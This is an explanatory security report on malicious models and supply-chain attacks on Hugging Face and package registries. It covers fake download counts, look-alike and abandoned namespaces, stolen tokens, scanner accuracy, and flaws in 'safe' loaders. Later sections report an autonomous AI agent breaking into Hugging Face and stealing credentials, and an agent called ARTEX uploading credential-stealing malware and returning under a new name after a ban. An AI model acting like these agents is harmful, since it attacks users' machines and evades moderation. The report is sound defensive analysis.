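If 20% of malicious uploaders buy counts, a high count raises the odds that a repository is malicious tenfold. A high count stops being evidence of safety when only about 1.9% of them do. In this example, 300 of a hub's three million repositories are malicious, so about six uploaders buying counts would be enough. Few repositories of either kind become popular honestly, so even a handful of fakes outnumbers the malicious ones that do.

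Even in the worst row, 999 in 1,000 repositories with a high count are harmless, so a user who avoided them all would give up many good models for very little safety. This result depends heavily on how common malicious uploads are. On ClawHub, the security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. At that rate, a skill with a high count would have a 0.7% chance of being malicious if the likelihood ratio were 0.05, and a 58% chance if it were 10.

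The ratio falls if harmless publishers also buy counts. If 5% of harmless publishers did so, alongside the 20% of malicious uploaders, about 6.9% of harmless repositories would have high counts and the ratio would drop from 10 to 2.9. Popularity would then be a weaker warning sign, but still no reason to trust a model.

The true value of b for Hugging Face is unknown, but the incidents in this section give a rough idea of what share of malicious repositories have high counts, whatever the cause. The fake Privacy Filter, the 31 fake Qwen2 repositories, the earlier fake from March and Düzgün's five models add up to 38 malicious repositories. Two of them, or 5%, passed 10,000 downloads, compared with 0.1% in the honest version of the example. This is a poor sample, because popular malware is more likely to make the news and 31 of the 38 came from one campaign. One of the two high counts also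 may not have been faked. Still, the sample doesn't support the idea that malicious models stay obscure.

Another hint comes from GitHub, where 16.7% of all repositories that received at least 50 stars in July 2024, the worst month in the data, had a fake-star campaign at some point by He and colleagues' criteria. If they are right that most repositories with such campaigns were malicious, a newly popular repository that month had roughly a one in ten chance of being malware.

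### What hubs do about it

The simplest defence is to stop counting repeats, as ClawHub does with its hourly limit and Hugging Face does for datasets. Such limits make it slower to inflate a count from one computer, and they would also keep a lot of innocent automated traffic out of the count. They don't stop someone who controls many accounts or addresses or, as ClawHub found, someone who has another way to change the counter.

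Hubs can also look for fake accounts and delete them along with their likes. GitHub bans bought and exchanged stars and removes many of them, but not consistently. A study by He and colleagues found malicious repositories that were still online after losing all their fake stars. Another repository first looked like a machine-learning project and gained a malware link six months later. After a year, it still had 175 of its 197 fake stars.

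Rankings can be harder to fake than raw counts. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns appeared in the available records of GitHub's trending page, which cover five programming languages. He and colleagues take this as a sign that GitHub's ranking formula filters out superficial popularity. Most campaigns may also have been too small to trend, since they averaged only about 200 fake stars per repository. But the fake Privacy Filter shows that a hub's trending list can fail badly.

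He and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stars from established users or from developers who have adopted the software, and quietly ignoring stars from suspicious accounts. This would make useful fake stars more expensive, but account age alone is a weak test because the accounts that starred repositories in groups had been active for about as long as ordinary users. Around 15% of accounts in fake-star campaigns also had a realistic mix of other activity.

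The count itself would become reassuring again only if a hub caught nearly all the fakes. In the worked example, suppose 20% of malicious uploaders buy counts and the hub removes nine in ten of those fakes before anyone sees them. That leaves 2% of malicious uploaders with fake counts, which is still enough to bring the ratio to about 1.

Fake-engagement detectors may be more useful for deciding which repositories to examine for malware. Hugging Face, unlike outsiders, can see the IP addresses and account histories behind a sudden burst of likes. If most of a new repository's likes come from accounts whose usernames follow one of two formats, a person should review its code before it reaches the top of the list. The security company Socket, working with He and colleagues, has already tried a version of this, and now warns customers when software they use has a history of fake stars. The warning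 applied to 283 of two million customer software inventories. ClawHub took a more general approach and began scanning every skill after the early attacks, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 later found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked.

### Signals that cost more to fake

The fake-star accounts on GitHub mostly gave stars and rarely reported bugs, proposed code changes or wrote comments, which take more effort. A model with detailed discussions from many users therefore used to be more convincing than one with only likes. But the data from He and colleagues end in 2024, and a language model can now write hundreds of plausible comments cheaply. Comments are better evidence if they contain something others can check, such as test results with the code to reproduce them.

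Stars are easy to buy, but use by independent projects is much harder to fake because other people have to build products on the code. A study by He and colleagues found 738 published software packages linked to repositories with fake-star campaigns, including 145 on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Half the packages had at least 380 stars, but 70% of the 738 had no other package in their registry that depended on them.

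The number of fine-tunes on Hugging Face that name a model as their parent is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attacker could create fine-tunes from fake accounts. A mention in the code of a well-known project is better evidence if the project's developers examined the model before adding it. Nguyen and colleagues' search of GitHub code suggests that many developers don't examine models first.

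Most fake-star repositories were active for only days, and the fake Privacy Filter was gone within hours of being discovered. A user who waits a month before trying a new model from an unknown uploader would therefore avoid many attacks of this kind. The month has to start from the latest change to the files. Waiting gives no protection if the files fetch their instructions from another website, as loader.py did.

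A link from a well-known company's own website is better evidence that a model comes from that company than any number of likes. An attacker would have to break into the site to fake the link, while the 667 likes on the fake Privacy Filter might have cost less than $100.

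## What does the uploader's name or reputation prove?

The namespace in a model's address identifies the hub account that published it. No two accounts on Hugging Face can have the same name at the same time, so a name is harder to fake than a download count. But someone who trusts a model because it comes from Meta is assuming that Meta owns the account, that nobody else can publish from it and that Meta wouldn't release anything harmful. Attackers have found ways around all of these assumptions.

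### Look-alike names

Typosquatting, or publishing under a name easily mistaken for a well-known one, is an old trick on software registries. In 2017 an attacker uploaded a package named crossenv to npm, which already hosted a popular build tool named cross-env. According to *typosquatting in package managers* (2025), more than 700 hosts downloaded the malicious package before anyone caught it. The same trick works with the names of organisations. Orca Security registered misspelled organisations such as "circelci" on GitHub, and found 158 repositories already referring to a malicious one.

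A Hugging Face address consists of a namespace followed by a model name, so an attacker can copy a model's name exactly and only has to invent a plausible namespace. In 2024, Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* listed organisations on the hub that strangers had set up under the names of companies including Facebook, Visa, SpaceX, Hyatt, Ericsson, T-Mobile and 23andMe. Several of these fake organisations hosted models with malicious code. For example, the repository alshaya/mobilenet was presented as coming from the Alshaya Group, a multinational retailer. Loading its weights file sent the user's environment variables, which often include access keys, to someone else's server. Hugging Face's scan had not flagged the file.

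Another impostor, facebook-llama, imitated Meta's real namespace, meta-llama. Its Python code contacted an outside website if the user had enabled trust_remote_code. This contact could have been the start of a theft, or a security researcher's proof that the code ran. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, 5stars217 (2024) guessed that many of the "malicious" uploads on the hub at the time came from bounty hunters and professional testers.

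5stars217 was one of those testers, and reported that the most effective method was to let a company's employees come to the attacker. Anyone could create an organisation under any unclaimed name, using any email address. Hugging Face sent out the invitations, so they looked official. Some engineers found the fake organisation on their own and asked to join. 5stars217 let them in with permission to upload, and some uploaded models. The company's staff really did make the models in an organisation like that, but a stranger can replace the files at any time.

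Look-alike names are fairly rare on the hub, and most seem to be harmless. Researchers compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 potentially malicious imitations. Only 10.4% of these had suspicious or harmful characteristics, which is about 164 models, or roughly one in 6,200 of all those compared. They also found 302 imitations among 127,011 organisations, 4.8% of which showed clear malicious intent. The comparison would have missed imitations of models outside the top 100, so the real numbers may be higher.

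A name that resembles another's is weaker evidence of malice on a model hub than on npm. Honest people who fine-tune a model usually include the original model's name in the new one, because users want to know what the fine-tune started from. The namespace is a better place to look for impostors.

Registries can search for look-alikes automatically by measuring edit distance, the number of single characters someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one name into another. The distance between crossenv and cross-env is 1, and between circelci and circleci it is 2. This works for typing mistakes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* also counts the fake Privacy Filter as typosquatting, but the fake model's namespace, Open-OSS, is four edits away from OpenAI. A search loose enough to catch it would also flag a huge number of innocent names. People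 click on Open-OSS because it sounds like a name OpenAI would use, not because they mistyped something.

### Abandoned names

A user who spells the address correctly can still get a stranger's model. When someone deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can then register its name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), both of Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that registering such names let them run their own code on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

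They explain the attack with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images:

1. DentalAI publishes the model, and other developers write the address DentalAI/toothfAIry into their programs.
2. DentalAI deletes its organisation from the hub. The programs can no longer download the model and get a "not found" error.
3. A stranger registers the name DentalAI, creates a repository called toothfAIry and uploads malicious files.
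4. The programs start working again, with the stranger's files.

The errors in step 2 at least give developers a chance to notice. Suppose instead that another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own namespace, and then deletes the DentalAI namespace. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, so every program keeps working. But if a stranger then registers DentalAI and creates a model with the old name, the stranger's repository takes priority over the redirect, and the programs load the malicious model without any error.

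Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models, which can deploy many models straight from Hugging Face. Google put a green check mark next to the models it had verified as deployable. Some of these models belonged to organisations that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the missing names, uploaded a model with a hidden remote connection and deployed it through Vertex AI. This gave them access to the container running the model, although the container had limited access to anything else. The same experiment on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry gave them the permissions of the machine that served the model, which an attacker could use to get into the customer's Azure account.

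The green check mark meant only that the model would run on Google's platform, but a customer could easily have taken it to mean that Google trusted the model. Google had also attached the mark to a name, so the mark remained after the owner had gone.

The problem extended beyond the two cloud platforms. A search of GitHub turned up thousands of repositories, including some popular projects, that referred to models whose namespaces anyone could claim. Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, offered several such models in its catalogue, so its users could receive a stranger's model without visiting Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable names in model cards, documentation, example notebooks and the default settings of programs.

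Saraf and Balassiano reported the issue to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. The researchers describe no equivalent change at Microsoft, and wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk still existed. Even with daily scans, a model can be deployed for up to a day after its owner's account disappears. The scans may also miss the model if a stranger registers the name before the next scan, because the account then exists again.

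None of this was new. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos of the software security firm Sonatype called it "repo-jacking by another name" and pointed out that some package platforms already prevent it by placing a "security-holding" package under the abandoned name. A hub could do the same by permanently reserving deleted names, or at least those that other people's programs still request. Some users would miss out on a short or attractive name, but that seems a minor drawback.

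Until then, pinning a revision protects users because the stranger's new repository won't contain the old commit. The repository's creation date is another clue, and programs can read it, according to Hugging Face's *HfApi Client*. If tutorials have recommended a model for three years and its repository is a week old, something is wrong.

### Stolen tokens and a breached hub

Attackers who can log in as a company don't have to imitate it. Programs usually log in to Hugging Face with a token, a secret string that stands in for a username and password. Developers sometimes publish tokens by mistake, for example by leaving one in public code. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that in December 2023 the firm Lasso Security found exposed tokens that gave access to over 600 accounts, belonging to organisations including Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anyone with a token that allows uploads can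 replace the real model at its existing address, and the page will still show the right name, badge, likes and downloads.

The more people who can publish from an account, the more likely it is that one of them will lose a token. In an example published with its software, Hugging Face's own organisation had 198 members. They may not all have had permission to change models, but a user who trusts a large organisation is relying on the habits of many people, and usually on automated build systems too.

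Attackers can also exploit trust in a helpful service. Hugging Face ran a bot that converted pickle weights to safetensors and proposed the converted files to the model's owner. HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious PyTorch model to impersonate this bot. The attacker could then propose changes to any model whose owner trusted the bot, and the owner would accept them to make the model safer. The attacker could also replace the models of people who used the service.

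Trust in an uploader's name also depends on Hugging Face's own security, because an intruder who could write to its storage could change a model without touching the publisher's account. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and stolen cloud and other sensitive internal credentials. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets, Spaces or its software supply chain. This is reassuring, because Hugging Face can see logs that outsiders can't.

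### Throwaway accounts

Most attackers have no reputation to lose. On 24 November 2026, a new account on Hugging Face published llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which looked like a fine-tune of Meta's Llama but contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that JFrog investigated and concluded with high confidence that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

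JFrog could tell this because the agent exposed its own secrets. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The malware collected the agent's secrets, including an OpenAI key, a database password and its task list, and uploaded them to Hugging Face. The agent then published nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a loading program would handle them.

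Five hours after the first upload, the account returned under a different name and uploaded another fake model, mistral-7b-utterance. This one contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning on it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of victims.

The agent had renamed its first account instead of creating a second one, so the account's internal ID stayed the same. A user who saw the new name would have had no reason to connect it with the old one, but Hugging Face could have done so immediately. Showing an account's age and previous names next to its current name would make this trick much less useful.

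Even a hub that did this would have to deal with attackers who open new accounts, as the one behind the fake Qwen2 models seems to have done. AI agents will probably make such attacks even easier to repeat, since they can write the code, fill in the model card and register again after each ban.

A new account is therefore a warning sign, but not a strong one. Suppose that 90% of malicious models and 10% of harmless ones come from accounts less than a month old (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is 9. If one model in 10,000 is malicious, a model from a new account has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being malicious, and one from an older account about a 1 in 90,000 chance. Someone who refuses to use models from new accounts would avoid most attacks, but would also reject about 1,100 harmless models for each malicious one. The benefit would shrink if attackers opened accounts months in advance,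 which only requires them to wait.

### What the verified badge checks

Some organisations on Hugging Face have a verified badge on their page. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* ties the badge to a verified domain name, the web address that an organisation owns. The setting that adds the badge is part of the paid Team and Enterprise plans, and it requires an administrator to approve anyone with a matching email address who wants to join. An older version of Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* describes a looser rule that let any user with a matching address join.

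The badge is good evidence of authenticity if people already know the domain. Whoever set up facebook-llama would have struggled to prove control of Meta's domain. The badge is much weaker evidence for an unfamiliar name. If the check covers only control of a domain, an attacker could buy a plausible one for a few dollars, pay for a plan and get a badge for an unknown organisation.

The badge verifies the organisation, not its models. A verified company can unknowingly publish a model with a backdoor, and someone with a stolen token can upload files to a verified organisation's account. A missing badge is weak evidence of malice, since hobbyists have no company domain and little reason to pay for a Team plan.

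People easily overlook a missing badge, and Protect AI complained in 2024 that developers who loaded a model through code couldn't tell whether it came from a verified organisation. Hugging Face has since added a function to its Python library, in version 0.36, that looks up an organisation and reports whether it is verified. The library's record for a model includes its author, downloads, likes and scan status but not the badge, so a program has to read the author's name from that record and then make a second request about the organisation.

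The usual line of code that loads a model by name doesn't check for a badge. A company that uses many models could add this check to its own systems with little work. The check would help most with re-registered names, because the new owner of DentalAI would presumably have to prove control of DentalAI's domain before getting a badge.

### What happened to trusted software packages

Model hubs are only a few years old, so package registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python) have a much longer record of what happens when people rely on a publisher's reputation.

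| Package | Popularity | Way in | Time to detection | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream (npm, 2018) | About 2 million downloads a week | The author gave the project to a volunteer | About six weeks | Millions of downloads, but the code targeted only the Copay bitcoin wallet |
| XZ Utils (2024) | Part of most Linux systems | A contributor spent over two years becoming a maintainer | About five weeks | Mainly test versions of Linux distributions |
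| Ultralytics (PyPI, December 2024) | About 60 million downloads in total | A flaw in the project's automated build system | About 12 hours for the first bad version | Put a cryptocurrency miner on computers that installed it |
| chalk, debug and 16 others (npm, September 2025) | Over 2 billion downloads a week combined | A phishing email to a maintainer | About two hours | Redirected cryptocurrency payments in browsers, with small known losses |
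| LiteLLM (PyPI, March 2026) | Tens of millions of downloads a month | A publishing token stolen through a compromised security scanner | Hours | Two bad versions that stole keys and passwords |

In the event-stream case, the package's author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it and willingly handed it to a volunteer who offered to maintain it. The volunteer added a small new component, which received its malicious code a few weeks later. Tarr did have a good record, but it was not evidence about the new maintainer, and the name on the package stayed the same.

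The XZ Utils attacker built up a good record from scratch. Under the name Jia Tan, they contributed useful work to the compression library for over two years before adding a backdoor that could have given access to a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. If the backdoor had been a little faster, it might have reached the stable versions of Linux that most servers run.

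In the September 2025 attack on npm, the maintainer of chalk and debug had two-factor authentication, which requires a temporary code as well as a password, but a phishing email led to a fake login page that captured both. Hugging Face lets organisations on its paid plans require two-factor authentication, and 5stars217 has suggested making it compulsory for popular repositories. This sensible rule would stop many thefts, but not if people type the code into a fake page. A week after the phishing attack, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through more than 500 npm packages. It searched infected computers for publishing tokens and used them to release infected versions of the victims' own packages.

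How attackers get in seems to affect how long an attack goes unnoticed. When they broke in through a stolen token, a phishing email or a build system, people spotted the first bad releases within hours, and the real maintainers were still around to disown them. Even so, the Ultralytics attackers published two more bad versions a few days later, using a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. The event-stream and XZ Utils attackers were maintainers themselves, so their releases surprised nobody. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and the table is missing slow attacks that nobody has found. Waiting a week before installing updates would have avoided the bad versions of Ultralytics, chalk, debug and LiteLLM. Waiting 30 days would have been about four days too short for XZ Utils and more than two weeks too short for event-stream.

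### How most malicious packages arrive

The takeovers are famous partly because they are unusual. Most attackers upload a new package under a misleading name. *TypoSmart* (2025) describes a detector for such names that covers six registries. In one month of use at a company, it helped remove 3,658 typosquatting packages. Even the Shai-Hulud worm affected only a fraction of that number. The figure doesn't show what share of all malicious packages rely on misleading names, and some of the 3,658 may have been harmless, but it suggests that this kind of attack is routine.

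Each of these packages usually reaches few people. An earlier version of *TypoSmart* cites research in which one typosquatting package led to hundreds of downloads. If each of the 3,658 packages had been downloaded 300 times, the total would be about 1.1 million. The 18 npm packages in the September 2025 attack normally get 2 billion downloads a week, or about 24 million in two hours. Many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions, so 24 million is an upper limit. Still, one rare takeover could plausibly expose more computers than thousands of ordinary typosquats.

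The fake Privacy Filter, the fake Qwen2 models and the ARTEX uploads on Hugging Face all appear to have come from accounts that the attackers set up themselves. In 2024, 5stars217 expected serious criminals to start hijacking popular accounts, as they had on npm, because that is the obvious way to reach many people. That may still happen. For now, a user who sticks to well-known publishers and checks the spelling of their names would avoid most of the attacks that researchers have reported on Hugging Face.

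### How much a good record is worth

A publisher's record is mainly evidence about the owner's intentions. Someone who has released useful models for five years under their own name has a lot to lose and has passed up many chances to cause harm. But a popular account is also worth more to a thief. The chance that an upload is malicious is roughly the chance that the owner is malicious plus the chance that someone else has taken over the account. With invented numbers for a single upload, the calculation might look like this:

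| | Unknown publisher | Well-known publisher |
|---|---|---|
| The owner is malicious | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Someone has taken over the account | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The upload is malicious for either reason | About 1 in 990 | About 1 in 9,900 |

In this example the well-known owner is a thousand times more trustworthy than the unknown one, but the upload is only ten times safer. That is still well worth having. Another ten years with a clean record would barely reduce the remaining risk, because 99% of it comes from takeovers. Better control over who can publish would reduce it more.

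The example also shows why it can make sense for each user to prefer famous publishers and for a hub to worry about those publishers most. If the unknown model has 100 users and the well-known one has a million, the expected number of people who receive a malicious upload is about 0.1 for the unknown model and 100 for the well-known one.

An uploader's record also describes past uploads, and the next one may be quite different. The GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026 are a small-scale example. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that two of them had a combined 1,946 downloads by 27 November, a day after the uploader activated the hidden malware by updating the chat template. Someone who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, and earlier users would have had no bad experiences to report.

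It makes sense to check an update from a trusted publisher more closely when something about the publisher has changed, such as a new maintainer, a transfer to another organisation or a sudden release after a year without one. These changes are usually innocent, but the event-stream attack followed a change of maintainer, and an acquisition can leave an old namespace open for a stranger to claim.

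## How common are malicious models, and what does a clean scan show?

Published rates of dangerous models on Hugging Face range from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 650,000, mostly because they count different things. Some include every model that could run code on a user's computer, while others include only models found to do harm.

### What the published counts include

The biggest figure comes from the security firm Protect AI, whose Guardian scanner checks models on the hub. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, or about 3.7% of the 1.41 million repositories scanned. The number of models is more useful than the number of issues, because one model can have many issues. But Guardian treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the author's intent, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. Not all 51,700 models are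 therefore attacks, though a cautious company might reasonably block them all. In an earlier search of over 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code.

JFrog (2025) analysed all the models that Hugging Face had marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning, and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog was launching a rival scanner at the time, so it had an interest in a high number. However, an independent study, *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a similar result in 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of their pickle files "unsafe", and the researchers inspected all 21 and found them harmless.

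Two research teams looked for models that were actually malicious. *Models Are Codes* (2024) reports finding 91 among more than 705,000 models during three months of monitoring. The attacks included stealing login details and giving the attacker remote control of the computer. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and watched what they did. They found 41 malicious models but describe only two as real-world malware. The other 39 probably include demonstrations by security researchers, like a model JFrog found that only opens the Windows calculator. Ali and Case also scanned 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, and reported no malicious ones.

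| Source | Models found | Models or repositories searched | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 51,700 | 1.41 million | 1 in 27 | Anything unsafe or suspicious |
| Protect AI, earlier | 3,354 | Over 400,000 | About 1 in 120 | Functions that can run arbitrary code |
| Ali and Case | 41 | 105,000 | 1 in 2,600 | Harmful actions when the model runs |
| *Models Are Codes* | 91 | Over 705,000 | 1 in 7,700 | Malicious code |
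| Ali and Case, real-world malware only | 2 | 105,000 | 1 in 52,500 | Apparent real attacks |

The figure of 1 in 650,000 comes from Düzgün's scan of the whole hub in November 2026, which found five malicious models. The scan missed models that the hub had already deleted, such as the first wave of fake Qwen2 repositories that autumn.

### A range for the base rate

A reasonable estimate is that between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 2,500 new uploads contain code that attacks the user's computer when the model loads or runs. The higher rate comes from counting all 41 models that Ali and Case found, and the lower one from counting only the two they call real-world malware. The rate in *Models Are Codes* falls between them, as does the 1 in 10,000 used in earlier examples.

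The lower rate is uncertain because it is based on only two models out of 105,000. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 430,000 to 1 in 15,000. Both ends of that range may be too low, since Ali and Case could not detect code that stayed inactive during their test. An older model that is still online is probably safer than a new upload, because people have had more time to report it.

The risk is also concentrated in certain file formats. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in 9.3% of the popular repositories they examined. If the share is similar across the hub and nearly all these attacks use pickle or another format that can run code, the rate among models in those formats is about ten times higher, between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 250.

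Nobody has published a comparable rate for backdoors in the weights. The scans behind these figures look for code that attacks a computer, so they would not detect a model that gives a wrong answer when its input contains a certain phrase.

### How scanners decide

The simplest scanners read the imports in a pickle file without running it, and flag the file if any import is on a list of dangerous functions. ModelScan, Protect AI's free tool, mainly works this way. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, also has a list of safe functions.

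A list of dangerous functions is never complete. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) points out that it would have to cover almost every Python library. The security firm's scanner, Fickling, permits only functions on a list of safe ones. This is harder to get around, but it raises false alarms about harmless models that use unusual functions.

Both kinds of list classify a function by its name, which is often not enough to tell whether its use is malicious. Python's getattr function, for example, fetches part of an object by name. YOLO, a family of models that detect objects in images, uses getattr to find one of its own methods, but an attacker can use it to reach a function that runs commands. JFrog attributes many of the false alarms it found to getattr.

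Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, checks how a file uses each function. It steps through the pickle instructions, recording what the risky ones would do instead of running them. It then removes the routine steps and uses a language model to assess whether the remaining ones are a normal part of rebuilding a model.

Ali and Case's scanner, ModelShield, runs the model in a separate process and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to a network. It traces each request back to the operation that caused it, so that PyTorch's own activity doesn't trigger an alarm. ModelShield had no false alarms on a test set from earlier research. Half of its scans took 12.3 seconds or less. At that speed, one computer would need more than a year to check three million models, but a large hub could easily split the work across many machines.

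Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three other scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle models. Ali and Case tested existing scanners on the 41 malicious models they had found.

| Scanner | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed | Models it failed to scan | Share of Ali and Case's 41 models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 4.9% | 8.4% | 20.7% | 29% |
| PickleScan | 28.7% | 0% | 1.7% | 56% |
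| Fickling | 99.5% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 80% |
| ModelAudit | – | – | – | 93% |
| DITTO | 0.7% | 0% | 0% | – |

The first two columns leave out the models that a scanner failed to scan, which makes ModelScan in particular look better. The omission may also partly explain why PickleScan missed nothing in one test and 44% in the other. The last column is biased in a different way, because it includes only models that ModelShield had caught.

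DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model it uses. With the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the 92. Those 24 were obvious demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes.

Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious models are rare. If 1 in 2,500 pickle models is malicious, DITTO would flag about 17 harmless models for each malicious one. PickleScan would flag about 700, even if it caught every attack. An "unsafe" label is therefore a good reason to choose another model or look more closely, but poor evidence that the uploader is malicious.

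The table also gives a rough likelihood ratio for a clean PickleScan result. If the scanner passes 44% of malicious models and 71.3% of harmless ones, the ratio is:

0.44 / 0.713 = 0.62

A clean result would then reduce the chance that a model is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 16,000. The ratio would be close to zero if PickleScan performed as well as it did in the test by Qin and colleagues. The 1 in 16,000 estimate is probably the better guide when an attacker is determined, because they can test a file against the public scanners before publishing it.

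### What the "Safe" label covers

Hugging Face scans every file with the antivirus program ClamAV each time someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. Cisco has announced an updated ClamAV engine for these scans. ClamAV catches ordinary malware but not pickle attacks, so a separate scan lists the imports in each pickle file and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face also searches for passwords and access keys published by mistake, and shows results from Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners. JFrog's scanner tries to extract and analyse any code it finds instead of flagging all of it. JFrog reported 25 malicious models that no other scanner had identified.

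According to Digregorio and colleagues, a file's final label is the most serious result from any scanner. A file gets the "Safe" label when no scanner reports a problem, even if none of them can read its format. If a file has no label, its scan may be unfinished or may have failed. Qin and colleagues found no valid scan result for 685 (about 7%) of the 9,544 pickle files in their sample of popular repositories.

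A scan of one file can also miss what that file will download later. JFrog describes a model labeled "Safe" that fetched and loaded a second, malicious model from another repository. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is not foolproof and that users are responsible for checking what they load.

### Six flaws in "safe" loading

If a scanner misses a malicious file, the software that loads it might still block the attack. In a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Digregorio and colleagues examined how well five popular machine-learning frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model hubs protect users.

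All five frameworks have at least one documented way to save a model that can run arbitrary code when someone loads it. Among the hubs, only Hugging Face documented any scanning. Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub documented no explicit security measures. PyTorch Hub mainly lists models on GitHub and runs Python code directly from their repositories.

The researchers then examined Keras's "safe mode" and Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced for scikit-learn models. Both promised to restore a complete model safely, and both describe the model's structure in JSON, a plain-text data format, instead of pickle. The researchers studied the source code and found three new flaws in each, all six of which let a model file run an attacker's code.

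The first flaw in Keras was that the loader accepted ordinary Python functions as parts of a model. After the developers restricted which functions the loader could import, the researchers got around this by using Keras's own internal functions, including one that switched safe mode off. The third flaw was that Keras ignored the safe mode setting without warning when a user loaded a model in an older format.

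Two of the flaws in Skops arose because it checked one part of an object's description but used another part to decide what to run. The third was in its tool for writing model cards, which silently fell back to a pickle-based loader for files that weren't in the expected format.

The developers have fixed all six flaws, but many people are slow to update. After the first Keras fix came out, versions from 2023 still got far more downloads than most newer ones. Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary.

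JSON can't run code by itself, but a program that turns it into Python objects can. The more kinds of object a format can describe, the more ways an attacker has to misuse the loader. ONNX, another format that Digregorio and colleagues examined, reduces this risk by allowing only a limited set of mathematical operations, so it can't represent some models.

### How the hub's scanners handled the test files

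With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded eleven test files, seven harmful and four harmless. The flaws had been public for several weeks by then, and the researchers did not try to disguise the files.

| Test files | Final label |
|---|---|
| Two Keras exploits, one Skops exploit and one Keras model with a malicious Lambda layer | Unsafe |
| Two Skops exploits | Safe |
| One Keras exploit | None, because JFrog's scan never finished |
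| Two Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer | Unsafe |
| Two Keras models with no Lambda layer | Safe |

A Lambda layer is a piece of custom Python code inside a Keras model. In the two harmless models, it did nothing at all.

The wrong "Safe" labels are the most worrying result. None of the scanners supported the Skops format, even though Hugging Face had promoted it as secure. JFrog's scanner returned "not a model" for these two files, while Protect AI's returned "No issue", which it also gives files it has checked and found clean. A label such as "Not checked" would be more useful.

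ClamAV found nothing in any of the eleven files, and PickleScan classified all of them as "not a pickle", although one was. Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners each caught an exploit that the other did not. Using the most serious result helps the hub catch more attacks, but it also lets a false alarm from one scanner mark a harmless model "Unsafe". The researchers chose these files to test particular weaknesses, so the results are not an estimate of how often the labels are wrong.

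### The fake model that no scanner flagged

In March 2026, an attacker exploited a similar gap with the fake Qwen2 model that had 108 downloads in three days. Its weights file was a tiny pickle that connected the user's computer to the attacker's server and let the attacker run commands on the user's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that every scanner on the hub showed either "No issue" or "Queued". The queued scanners still hadn't finished checking the model after three days.

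The harmful command was in plain text, but the scanners missed it because the attacker had packed the file in an old format that only PyTorch could open. Researchers had already published this weakness. PyTorch's current default settings should have blocked the command anyway, so users with old versions or with the restriction switched off were most at risk.

A much simpler check of the file's size would have caught it. Its settings described a language model with 24 layers, which would need about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10 kilobytes. The uploader also changed the repository 12 times in two days, including five times in 11 minutes. This may have been ordinary debugging, but it is also how someone would test different versions against the hub's scanners.

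### How safety labels affect users

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact, without mentioning that the study was about security. Of the 62 respondents, 53 had loaded or shared models, and the results cover only those 53. Nine of them worked mainly in cybersecurity.

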